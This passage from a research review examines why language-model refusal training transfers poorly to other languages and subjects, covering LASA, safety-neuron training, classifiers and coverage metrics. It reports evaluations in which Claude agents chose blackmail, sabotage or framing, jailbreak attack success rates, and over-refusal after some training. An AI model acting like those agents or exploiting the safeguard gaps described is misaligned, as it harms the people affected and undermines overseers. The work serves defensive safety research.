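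LASA doesn't show whether the weak-trigger or the missing-mechanism explanation is right, though. The note is an English sentence with an explicit instruction to refuse, so it could work just as well if the model's own link between recognizing harm and refusing were weak or absent. Aziz and colleagues' correction, which added a direction to the activations instead, often failed in Qwen and Llama even after its classifier had flagged a request. A written instruction may work better because models are trained extensively to follow instructions, but LASA also trained its models to respond to the note, so the two methods are hard to compare directly.

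LASA was less useful when the model had to work out a hidden meaning. On requests written partly in emoji, it reduced attack success from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the original words, but only from 33% to 11% when the meaning was less direct. One of the standard methods brought attack success on the less direct requests down to 4%. Yang and colleagues attribute LASA's weaker result to meanings that take several steps to infer and may not be present at the chosen layer. A harmful specialist request could cause the same problem if its danger becomes clear only after technical reasoning.

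### Training only selected neurons

Zhang and colleagues updated only the neurons that seemed important for safety in English, about 0.5–0.6% of the parameters, and froze the rest. For training data, they translated 802 harmful English requests with refusals into other languages. They reasoned that the model would learn to use these neurons for harmful requests in Thai or Bengali because nothing else could change.

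They compared this with training the same number of random neurons and with training the whole model. The table shows average attack success on MultiJail:

| Model | Before training | Random neurons | Whole model | English safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in every model. The choice of neurons was crucial in Qwen on this test, but random neurons gave more than half of the improvement in the other two models. Many different neurons can therefore be trained to produce refusals, as the random-expert experiments also suggested for mixture-of-experts models.

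Training the whole model was almost as effective as training selected neurons in Qwen and Llama, so the main advantage of selecting neurons may be that it preserves other abilities. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 85.0% to 79.7% after training the whole model, but only to 84.1% after training the selected neurons. Gemma's score fell from 79.0% to 12.9% after training the whole model. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the training probably broke the model or made it refuse exam questions. Better settings might have avoided this, so Gemma is a poor test of whole-model training.

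Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with other published ones, but some of the figures in that comparison are identical for different models, which suggests copying errors. The comparisons with random neurons and whole-model training are more useful because they test the choice of neurons.

To test transfer, they trained Llama on all but one of their languages and measured attack success in the one they had left out. The ranges cover the two test sets:

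| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 13–19% | 3–8% |
| Afrikaans | 19–27% | 2–4% |
| Korean | 30% | 4–8% |
| Nepali | 27–56% | 7–14% |
| Bengali | 66–73% | 13–15% |

When the training included Bengali, attacks in Bengali succeeded 0.6% of the time on AdvBench-x and 6.0% on MultiJail. Training in other languages therefore gave most of the protection, and Bengali examples added some more. It is unclear whether this transfer depends on the choice of neurons, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with random neurons or the whole model. Training in varied languages might be enough to produce similar transfer.

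Choosing which parts of a model to train doesn't guarantee broad transfer either. Expert repair, which does this for mixture-of-experts models, worked well on new requests but usually poorly on new kinds of rewording.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The methods described so far teach a model to recognize harm or refuse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to improve Claude's judgement more generally. They tested Claude as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Handling these dilemmas is different from answering a harmful request, but it is a good test of whether training carries over to new situations.

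Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the test, in all of which the model behaved well. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to the same kind of case with extra instructions, such as a reminder to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethical considerations more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

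In another set of training examples, a user described a difficult ethical situation and the model gave advice, without facing the dilemma itself or using any tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the agent test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit for misaligned behaviour, whereas training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment on audits that differed from the training cases.

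Finished models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the original test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the test-like cases. The original test alone would not have revealed this difference.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, but the quality of the answers could also explain their results. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have added better reasons, corrected bad advice, or both. To separate these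 effects, researchers could train one model on the recommended actions alone and another on the same actions with the reasons included.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reward training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about its intended values affects how it generalizes. Two models with the same later alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

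OpenAI had less success with a related approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned AIs did not give substantially better results than training on documents about misaligned ones, at least in realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about misaligned AIs had some effect in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Differences in the documents, models or tests could explain why the two companies got different results.

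Kutasov and colleagues made a small change to chat exercises containing harmful requests. They added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task and made the background instructions more varied, but kept the users' messages the same. Safety in the agent tests improved faster with the modified exercises than with the originals. This suggests that a model's good behavior can be limited to contexts that look like a plain chat, and that training with varied contexts makes this less likely.

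Training against benchmarks can improve safety beyond those benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten problems, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents tried to raise scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. Using several measures may have prevented some of the narrow learning that Kutasov and colleagues saw with test-like cases.

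Broad transfer still seems to be the exception. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice experiment, in which one kind of data generalized unusually well after more obvious kinds had failed. Kutasov and colleagues also did not test other languages, so better behaviour by an agent in English may not mean more reliable refusals in Swahili.

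### Separate classifiers as a partial substitute

A separate classifier can protect against some inputs that safety training does not reach. The developer can train it on harmful and harmless examples in many languages, and on versions rewritten as code, technical prose or informal text. This may be easier than giving the main model equally varied safety training. A component that only detects harm doesn't have to preserve the ability to write good answers, so it can use a broader training set, as Yang and colleagues point out for their own small classifier.

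Zhang and colleagues cite the multilingual classifiers PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and CultureGuard, which also tries to account for cultural differences. But a classifier can fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Translated examples may miss local expressions, and rewritten ones may not cover new styles.

A classifier adds more protection when it fails on different requests from the model. Suppose that, of all harmful Swahili requests, a model answers 13% and a classifier misses 20%. If the failures are independent, 2.6% of the requests get through both. If the classifier misses every request that the model answers, the rate stays at 13%. Training both on the same translated examples could make shared failures more likely.

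Regular testing can find some of these weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to look for ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared its results with those of public programmes that pay people to find such weaknesses. A developer could use the failures found this way as new training examples, including in languages with few human testers.

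Classifiers can also block many legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, or about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the error rate on harmless requests is higher in Swahili, Swahili speakers will have their legitimate requests blocked more often.

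Even a very accurate classifier doesn't make the model itself safer. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the classifier out, and a classifier that screens for dangerous topics may miss insecure code or a harmful tool call in an otherwise ordinary task.

### The missing over-refusal figures

The best multilingual results don't show whether the training also made models refuse more harmless requests. Yang and colleagues report no over-refusal test for LASA, Al Sahili measured only safety, and Zhang and colleagues give no over-refusal rate in their main results. The neuron training used only harmful requests paired with refusals, so it didn't directly train the model to keep answering harmless requests that look sensitive.

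These studies provide some evidence that the models remained useful and had not started refusing everything. LASA slightly raised average scores on general benchmarks, both in English and in other languages, and training the selected neurons preserved most of the models' ability in mathematics and general knowledge. But a model that solves mathematics problems could still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to store a poisonous cleaning product safely.

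Over-refusal is a particular risk in LASA because a false alarm gives the model an explicit instruction to refuse. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful requests through. The best threshold might also vary between languages, and setting it would require at least some examples from languages not used in training.

Refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) rose after expert repair, which also targets selected parts of a model. They did not rise after PurpCode's training, which included a check for such refusals.

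The missing test for LASA would be fairly simple. Native speakers could write pairs of harmful and harmless Swahili requests on the same subjects, and researchers could check whether training widened the harm gap between them or only made the model refuse both more often.

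## How could the coverage of safety training be measured?

Software developers measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by its code coverage, the share of its lines that run during the tests. If the tests run 850 of 1,000 lines, coverage is 85%, and the developer can see which 150 lines the tests did not run. A similar measure for language models would let a developer list the experts, neurons or features that safety training in English had not exercised, and write examples to reach them.

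But even in software, running a line doesn't show that it works. A line that divides a total by the number of items works in a test with five items and fails when there are none, yet it counts as covered after the first test. The problem is worse in language models because every request to a dense model passes through the same matrix operations, so ordinary code coverage is close to 100% after a single request. Researchers count active neurons or features instead, but the same neuron can contribute to a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Swahili.

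Coverage can describe training data or test data. Safety training may have changed little where training coverage is low, and unsafe behaviour could go unnoticed where test coverage is low.

### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage comes from DeepXplore, a 2017 system for testing smaller neural networks. It is the share of a network's $N$ neurons whose activation $a_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

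$$\text{NC} = \frac{|\{n : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some test input } x\}|}{N}$$

A multi-range version, called k-multisection neuron coverage, is stricter. It divides each neuron's normal range of activations into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\text{sections of neuron } n \text{ that the tests reach})$$

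Suppose a neuron's activation normally ranges from 0 to 10, and three tests produce activations of 1.2, 1.8 and 7.0. If a neuron counts as covered once its activation exceeds 1, this neuron is covered. If the range is instead divided into five equal sections, the tests have reached only two of them, 0–2 and 6–8, so the neuron's coverage is 40%.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether such measures suit language models. They ruled out the multi-range version because finding each neuron's normal range would mean running the model on all its training data. The hidden states for 8,000 requests, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes. At that rate, the hidden states for all the training data would take up about 2.6 million terabytes. Recording only each neuron's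 minimum and maximum would save nearly all that space, but the model would still have to process the data again.

They tested ordinary neuron coverage on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 everyday requests, added 500 of another kind, and measured how much coverage rose relative to its starting value. These are the averages over the four models:

| 500 requests added | Attention blocks | Feed-forward blocks |
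|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of everyday requests | +3.2% | +0.9% |
| Plain harmful requests | +6.2% | +2.4% |
| Harmful requests reworded to get past safeguards | +15.2% | +3.0% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage was relatively effective, since paraphrases added little to it and reworded harmful requests added more. However, two of the models showed the same pattern without any safety training. The reworded requests often followed unusual templates, which could activate new neurons whether or not a model has learned anything about refusing.

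In the feed-forward blocks of Pythia-12B, one of the models without safety training, the 1,500 everyday requests alone produced 93% coverage. A developer could therefore report very high neuron coverage for a model that had never learned to refuse. The researchers also set a separate threshold for each model, from 0.1 to 50, so we can't use the percentages to compare how well the tests covered each model.

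### Counting kinds of harm

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced neurons with a small number of directions related to harm. They first ran a calibration set of 100 varied harmful requests through the model. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept 64 directions at each of several middle layers.

In the second stage, they measure how far each test request $x$ lies along each direction $v_j$, starting from the average calibration request $\mu_0$:

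$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot \big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

The third stage turns these scores into six measures of coverage. Three look at single directions and three at combinations:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which some test request scores above a threshold |
| Top-K feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the K strongest for some request |
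| Feature intensity coverage | Share of intensity ranges reached, over all directions |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of clusters of similar harmful requests that the tests visit |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of directions that some request activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with a test request far from the centre |

Feature intensity coverage is the counterpart of multi-range neuron coverage. It is practical here because it needs ranges for only 64 directions, and the calibration set provides those ranges.

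With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs. In one case study, the request that added the most pairs activated 24 directions at once, so it covered 276 pairs, or about 14%. The request was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. A request can therefore add a lot of coverage without testing refusal.

On average, though, harmless requests added very little. Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench or the toxic part of OR-Bench, another safety benchmark, and added different kinds of requests. The table compares the average change in the six RACC measures with the average change in five neuron-level ones, across three models with about 7 billion parameters each:

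| Requests added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Reworded harmful requests that the model answered | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron-level measures rose most for harmless requests, which is the opposite of what a safety test needs. This is compatible with the 2024 results, because in both studies the measures rose most for text unlike what was already in the set. Zhou and colleagues started with everyday requests and added harmful ones, while Wei and colleagues did the reverse. Plain neuron coverage barely moved in the newer study because it was already 99–100% at the start.

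RACC scores also rise with the variety of the requests. Wei and colleagues built sets of 100 harmful requests that covered 2, 5 or 10 categories of harm. The average RACC score was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten than with two, while the neuron-level average changed by less than 4%.

The most practical use of a coverage measure is to find the useful requests in a large pool. Wei and colleagues mixed useful harmful requests with an equal number of paraphrases and harmless requests, then chose batches by how much coverage each added. After they had chosen half the batches, 70% of the requests selected with RACC were useful on SORRY-Bench and 67% on OR-Bench. The neuron-level measures reached only 25% and 38%, below the 50% expected from random selection.

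RACC is less dependable at identifying difficult requests. In Wei and colleagues' figures for the Vicuna model on SORRY-Bench, ordinary harmful requests at every setting raised the single-direction scores at least as much as reworded requests that the model had answered. This contradicts their statement that the reworded requests raised the scores more, whatever settings they chose.

It is also doubtful that the directions measure refusal. The method subtracts the average harmful request, which removes whatever harmful requests have in common and leaves only their differences. What it removes could include much of the general harm signal that triggers refusal. The directions that Wei and colleagues inspected mostly represented subjects, such as weapons, workplace harassment and self-harm. RACC is therefore better understood as a measure of how many kinds of harm a test set includes.

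The calibration set limits which kinds the method can count. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and tested it on two others, the score was 25% lower than in a test on the same two. If the calibration requests are all in English, the method has no direction for anything that only Swahili requests activate, so a test set could score very well without containing any Swahili. Adding Swahili calibration requests might help, but some of the 64 directions would then probably distinguish languages instead of kinds of harm. Wei and colleagues left other languages for future work.

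### Finding features missing from the training data

To improve safety training, developers need to know what the training data lack. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measured this with features from a sparse autoencoder. They compared the training data with an anchor set, a large collection of text that represents the target task. A feature counts as active in a text if its activation on any token exceeds a threshold. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each feature was relevant to the task, based on the passages that activated it most strongly.

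If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ and $F_{\text{train}}$ are the relevant features active in at least one text of each collection, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F_{\text{train}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}, \qquad F_{\text{missing}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{train}}$$

The missing features are those active somewhere in the anchor set but nowhere in the training data. Suppose the anchor set activates ten relevant features, and the training data activate six of them plus one relevant feature that the anchor set doesn't activate. Four features are missing, but the coverage formula gives 7/10, or 70%, because it also counts the feature outside the anchor set. Counting only features active in both would give 60%, which matches the four missing features.

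Li and colleagues then generated data to fill each gap. They gave a language model a description of the missing feature and had it write a few candidate texts. They picked one candidate that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, and used the pair as examples when they asked for more texts. They kept only new texts that passed the activation threshold. One of the features activated on questions about cheating in school exams.

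They tried the method on four tasks. Toxicity detection, in which the model has to recognize harmful user requests, was the closest to safety training. Training on the new texts raised the detection score from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100. The best of seven other ways of writing data reached 58.8. Across the training sets they compared, feature coverage and the detection score had a correlation of 0.95.

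Li and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is more convincing than the correlation. They filled 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the gaps, and the score rose each time. Writing more texts for the same features helped much less, so the variety of features seems to have mattered more than the amount of data, at least for this task.

A developer could apply this to safety training by using harmful requests in many languages and specialist subjects as the anchor set and comparing them with the existing safety examples. Features that only the Swahili or biology requests activated would count as missing from the safety examples. But *Less is Enough* did not test refusal training, and a model can learn to recognize harm without refusing. Many of the missing features might also represent Swahili vocabulary or grammar. Filling those gaps could be unnecessary if Swahili requests already trigger the same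 refusal mechanism as English ones.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) also uses a labelled dictionary of features, but to look for gaps in test sets and in models' abilities. A developer could use the two approaches together, since a feature missing from both the safety training and the safety tests is a particularly good place to check for hidden failures.

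### Different searches can find different parts

Feature coverage would be easier to trust if every sparse autoencoder found the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million tokens' worth of activations and comparing each with a reference that had seen 500 million. They paired the features one to one. A strict match required both the direction that detects a feature and the direction that writes it back to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. The table shows the share of strict matches for two kinds of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B:

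| Training tokens | BatchTopK autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even the autoencoders trained on little data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual features are reproducible. In one moderately similar pair of features, the smaller autoencoder's feature responded to medical words, while the reference's responded to mathematical expressions and code. The same safety training data could appear to cover medicine or to miss it, depending on which autoencoder a developer used.

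More data clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how reproducible the reference is. Measuring that would require training two autoencoders on 500 million tokens each. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders learned substantially different features from the same data when only the random starting point changed. Other work they cite suggests that the unstable features individually carry little information and fall within the same small groups of directions in each training run. Coverage of such groups may therefore be more reproducible than coverage of single features.

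Refusal circuits pose a similar problem. Yu and colleagues ran independent searches for them in one Llama-3-8B checkpoint. Each circuit they found could produce refusals by itself, but the average overlap between two circuits (neurons in both divided by neurons in either) was only 0.26.

If each circuit had 10,376 neurons, like the one found in the pretrained model, an overlap of 0.26 would mean that two circuits shared about 4,280 neurons, or 41% of each. Two random sets of that size would share only about 100. So the searches found many of the same neurons, but most of each circuit was different.

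Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through training by starting each search from the previous checkpoint's result. Circuits from neighbouring checkpoints then overlapped by 0.78–0.98. This looks much more stable, but some of the similarity comes from the starting point, so the overlap can't establish that the model has one true circuit that changes slowly.

For the pretrained models, the test of whether a circuit refuses on its own used 50 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored 100%. Even if a circuit refused all 50 requests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

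The low overlap makes a list of exercised parts hard to interpret. Safety training might strengthen one refusal circuit while an auditor's search finds another that shares 41% of its neurons with the first. The auditor would then report that training had missed 59% of the refusal circuit, even if the model refused every harmful request. Training could also exercise every neuron on the auditor's list while a Swahili request depended on neurons the search had not found.

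Parts of a model that safety training leaves unchanged may also matter little, because so many parts can learn to refuse. When Yu and colleagues trained only the neurons in a refusal circuit, attack success on HarmBench fell to between 5% and 11% in their three models. Training an equal number of random neurons lowered it to between 13% and 20%, so a developer who had missed the circuit entirely would still have achieved roughly 60–80% of the improvement.

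Interventions can also mislead if researchers leave out a random control. In Qwen-2.5-7B, switching off random neurons raised attack success from 33% to 64%, more than half the increase that Yu and colleagues got by switching off the refusal circuit. In Llama-3-8B, switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

### Activation and causal tests can give different answers

Two measures of coverage can give very different results for the same training. In an invented example, a developer uses English conversation to train a model with eight experts to refuse harmful requests. The training text activates experts 1 to 4 often, experts 5 and 6 a handful of times because it includes a few foreign names and phrases, and experts 7 and 8 never.

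The developer then runs a causal test on three groups of harmful requests. For each expert that a group uses, the developer restores the expert's weights to their values from before safety training and changes nothing else. The expert passes if this lowers the group's refusal rate by at least five percentage points more than restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights does. A pass means that the safety training of that expert contributes to refusal for that group.

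| Input group | Experts it uses | Activated in training | Passed the causal test | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English conversation | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1, 2, 3 (75%) | 97% |
| Swahili conversation | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 (25%) | 45% |
| English biology | 2, 4, 7, 8 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) | 95% |

Training activated six of the eight experts, so activation coverage is 75% overall. Only experts 1, 2 and 3 passed the causal test for any group, so coverage by that test is 38%.

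The share of experts that training activated is a poor guide to refusal rates in the Swahili and biology rows. Training activated every expert that Swahili requests use, but experts 5 and 6 received too few examples to change much, and the model refuses fewer than half of the requests. Training missed half of the experts that biology requests use, yet the model refuses 95% of those requests, perhaps because expert 2 and the shared attention blocks are enough to produce refusals.

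Theory also suggests that activating an expert once isn't enough. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) studies a simplified mixture-of-experts model and notes that recovering every expert's function over its whole range of inputs would require enough exposure to data. A more useful activation measure would at least record how often each expert runs on harmful requests and in which contexts.

The causal test gives better evidence than activation, but it can also mislead. If two experts can each produce a refusal, restoring either one alone changes nothing, so the test misses both. The developer would have to restore them together, and the number of pairs grows quickly: eight experts form only 28, but the 128 experts in a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B form 8,128. Restoring old weights can also disrupt parts of the model that have since adapted to the new ones, which is also a problem when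 restoring routing.

Testing every expert in a real model would also take a lot of compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so restoring them one at a time for 100 harmful requests in each of three groups would take about 1.8 million answers. Researchers would need to test groups of experts first and then divide only the groups that affect refusal.

### Holding out whole languages and subjects

A developer can avoid most of these problems by measuring behaviour. The developer leaves a language or subject out of the safety training, then tests whether the model refuses harmful requests in it. If attack success is $c_{\text{before}}$ before training, $c_{\text{out}}$ after training without the language and $c_{\text{in}}$ after training with it, the share of the protection that transfers is

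$$\text{transfer} = \frac{c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{out}}}{c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{in}}}$$

When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of their safety-neuron training of Llama, training on the other languages still gave Bengali roughly 80–90% of the protection it got when it was included in the training. This figure can be measured without identifying any neurons, and it includes the protection from any backup mechanism that works.

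The value of a held-out test depends heavily on what is held out. Hindi and Marathi share most of their tokens, so a model trained on Hindi may do well in Marathi without having learned anything that helps in Amharic. Holding out a whole script or a group of related languages is a harder and more informative test. Similarly, good results on biology after training on chemistry may be weak evidence of how the model will do on law. Languages and subjects can also interact. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests on general topics in Swahili and on biology in English, but still answer harmful biology requests in Swahili.

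Developers rarely start from a model with no exposure to the held-out language, such as Bengali. The pretraining text may contain refusals in that language, and an open chat model has usually already had safety training, though outsiders don't know which languages it covered. Measuring attack success before and after the new training partly corrects for this, but the earlier exposure may still make the new training transfer more easily to the held-out language.

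The tests need to be fairly large. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. The developer also needs matched harmless requests to detect over-refusal. An item response model can help to distinguish weak safety coverage in a language from an unusually difficult set of requests.

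A behavioural test shows where refusal fails but not why. It also covers only the combinations that someone thought to try. Measurements of the model's internals could help with both problems by suggesting new inputs to test and narrowing down the cause of a failure.

### A combined procedure and its costs

A developer could combine these methods in the following order. The procedure draws on separate studies, none of which tested it as a whole, and the numbers of answers are illustrative.

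| Step | What it would establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test matched harmful and harmless requests in 20 languages and 5 subjects | Where refusal fails or becomes indiscriminate | 20,000 answers at 200 per combination, plus native speakers with subject knowledge |
| Ask the model to explain the requests in the failing combinations | Whether it understands them | One more answer per request, and people to check the explanations |
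| Compare harm signals and active features with those for the same requests in English | Which internal parts to examine | Access to the weights, computing time, and at least two feature dictionaries |
| Change those parts, and random parts for comparison | Whether they affect refusal | 8,000 answers per combination for 20 groups of parts, each with a random control |
| Train on some of the failing combinations and hold out the rest | Whether the remedy generalizes | At least one training run per held-out group, and repeats to measure random variation |

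Measurement starts with behaviour because a long list of untouched neurons is no reason for concern if the model reliably refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. RACC could reduce the work in the first step by removing near-duplicates from a pool of candidate requests before anyone translates them. It requires the model to process each request but not to generate an answer.

With this order, the first step could miss an entire kind of input. To reduce that risk, the developer could run a large, varied sample of real requests through a sparse autoencoder and look for features that the tests never activate. People would then write new tests for the features most relevant to harm. A gap found with two independently trained autoencoders would be less likely to be an accident of the features one of them happened to learn.

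The third step can require only modest compute for a small model. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) reports training a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features in about 28 minutes on one GPU. Collecting activations from 322,000 examples took 15 hours on four GPUs, or 60 GPU-hours, so running the model used most of the compute. Much larger models would need more, and Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that learning reproducible features takes far more data than achieving good reconstruction.

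Finding a refusal circuit also takes fairly little data and compute. Yu and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer, and only 50 updates to the switches that turn neurons on or off. One search can miss most of the neurons that another finds, so the developer should repeat the search several times. The developer should also test each circuit on harmless requests.

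The intervention in the fourth step should depend on whether the suspected cause is a weak trigger, a missing mechanism or rerouting, because each requires a different test.

The final step is probably the most expensive for a large model, because each held-out group needs its own training run. Holding out several unrelated languages at once can save money, but it removes more of the variety that may help safety to transfer. The developer should choose the held-out combinations before looking at the results, because otherwise they might keep adjusting the training until it worked on those particular languages.

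Outside researchers can carry out only the first two steps on a closed model, since the others require its activations or weights. They also usually don't know which languages and subjects the safety training included. A developer could make these researchers' tests much more informative by publishing a list of those languages and subjects, even without releasing the training data or the model.
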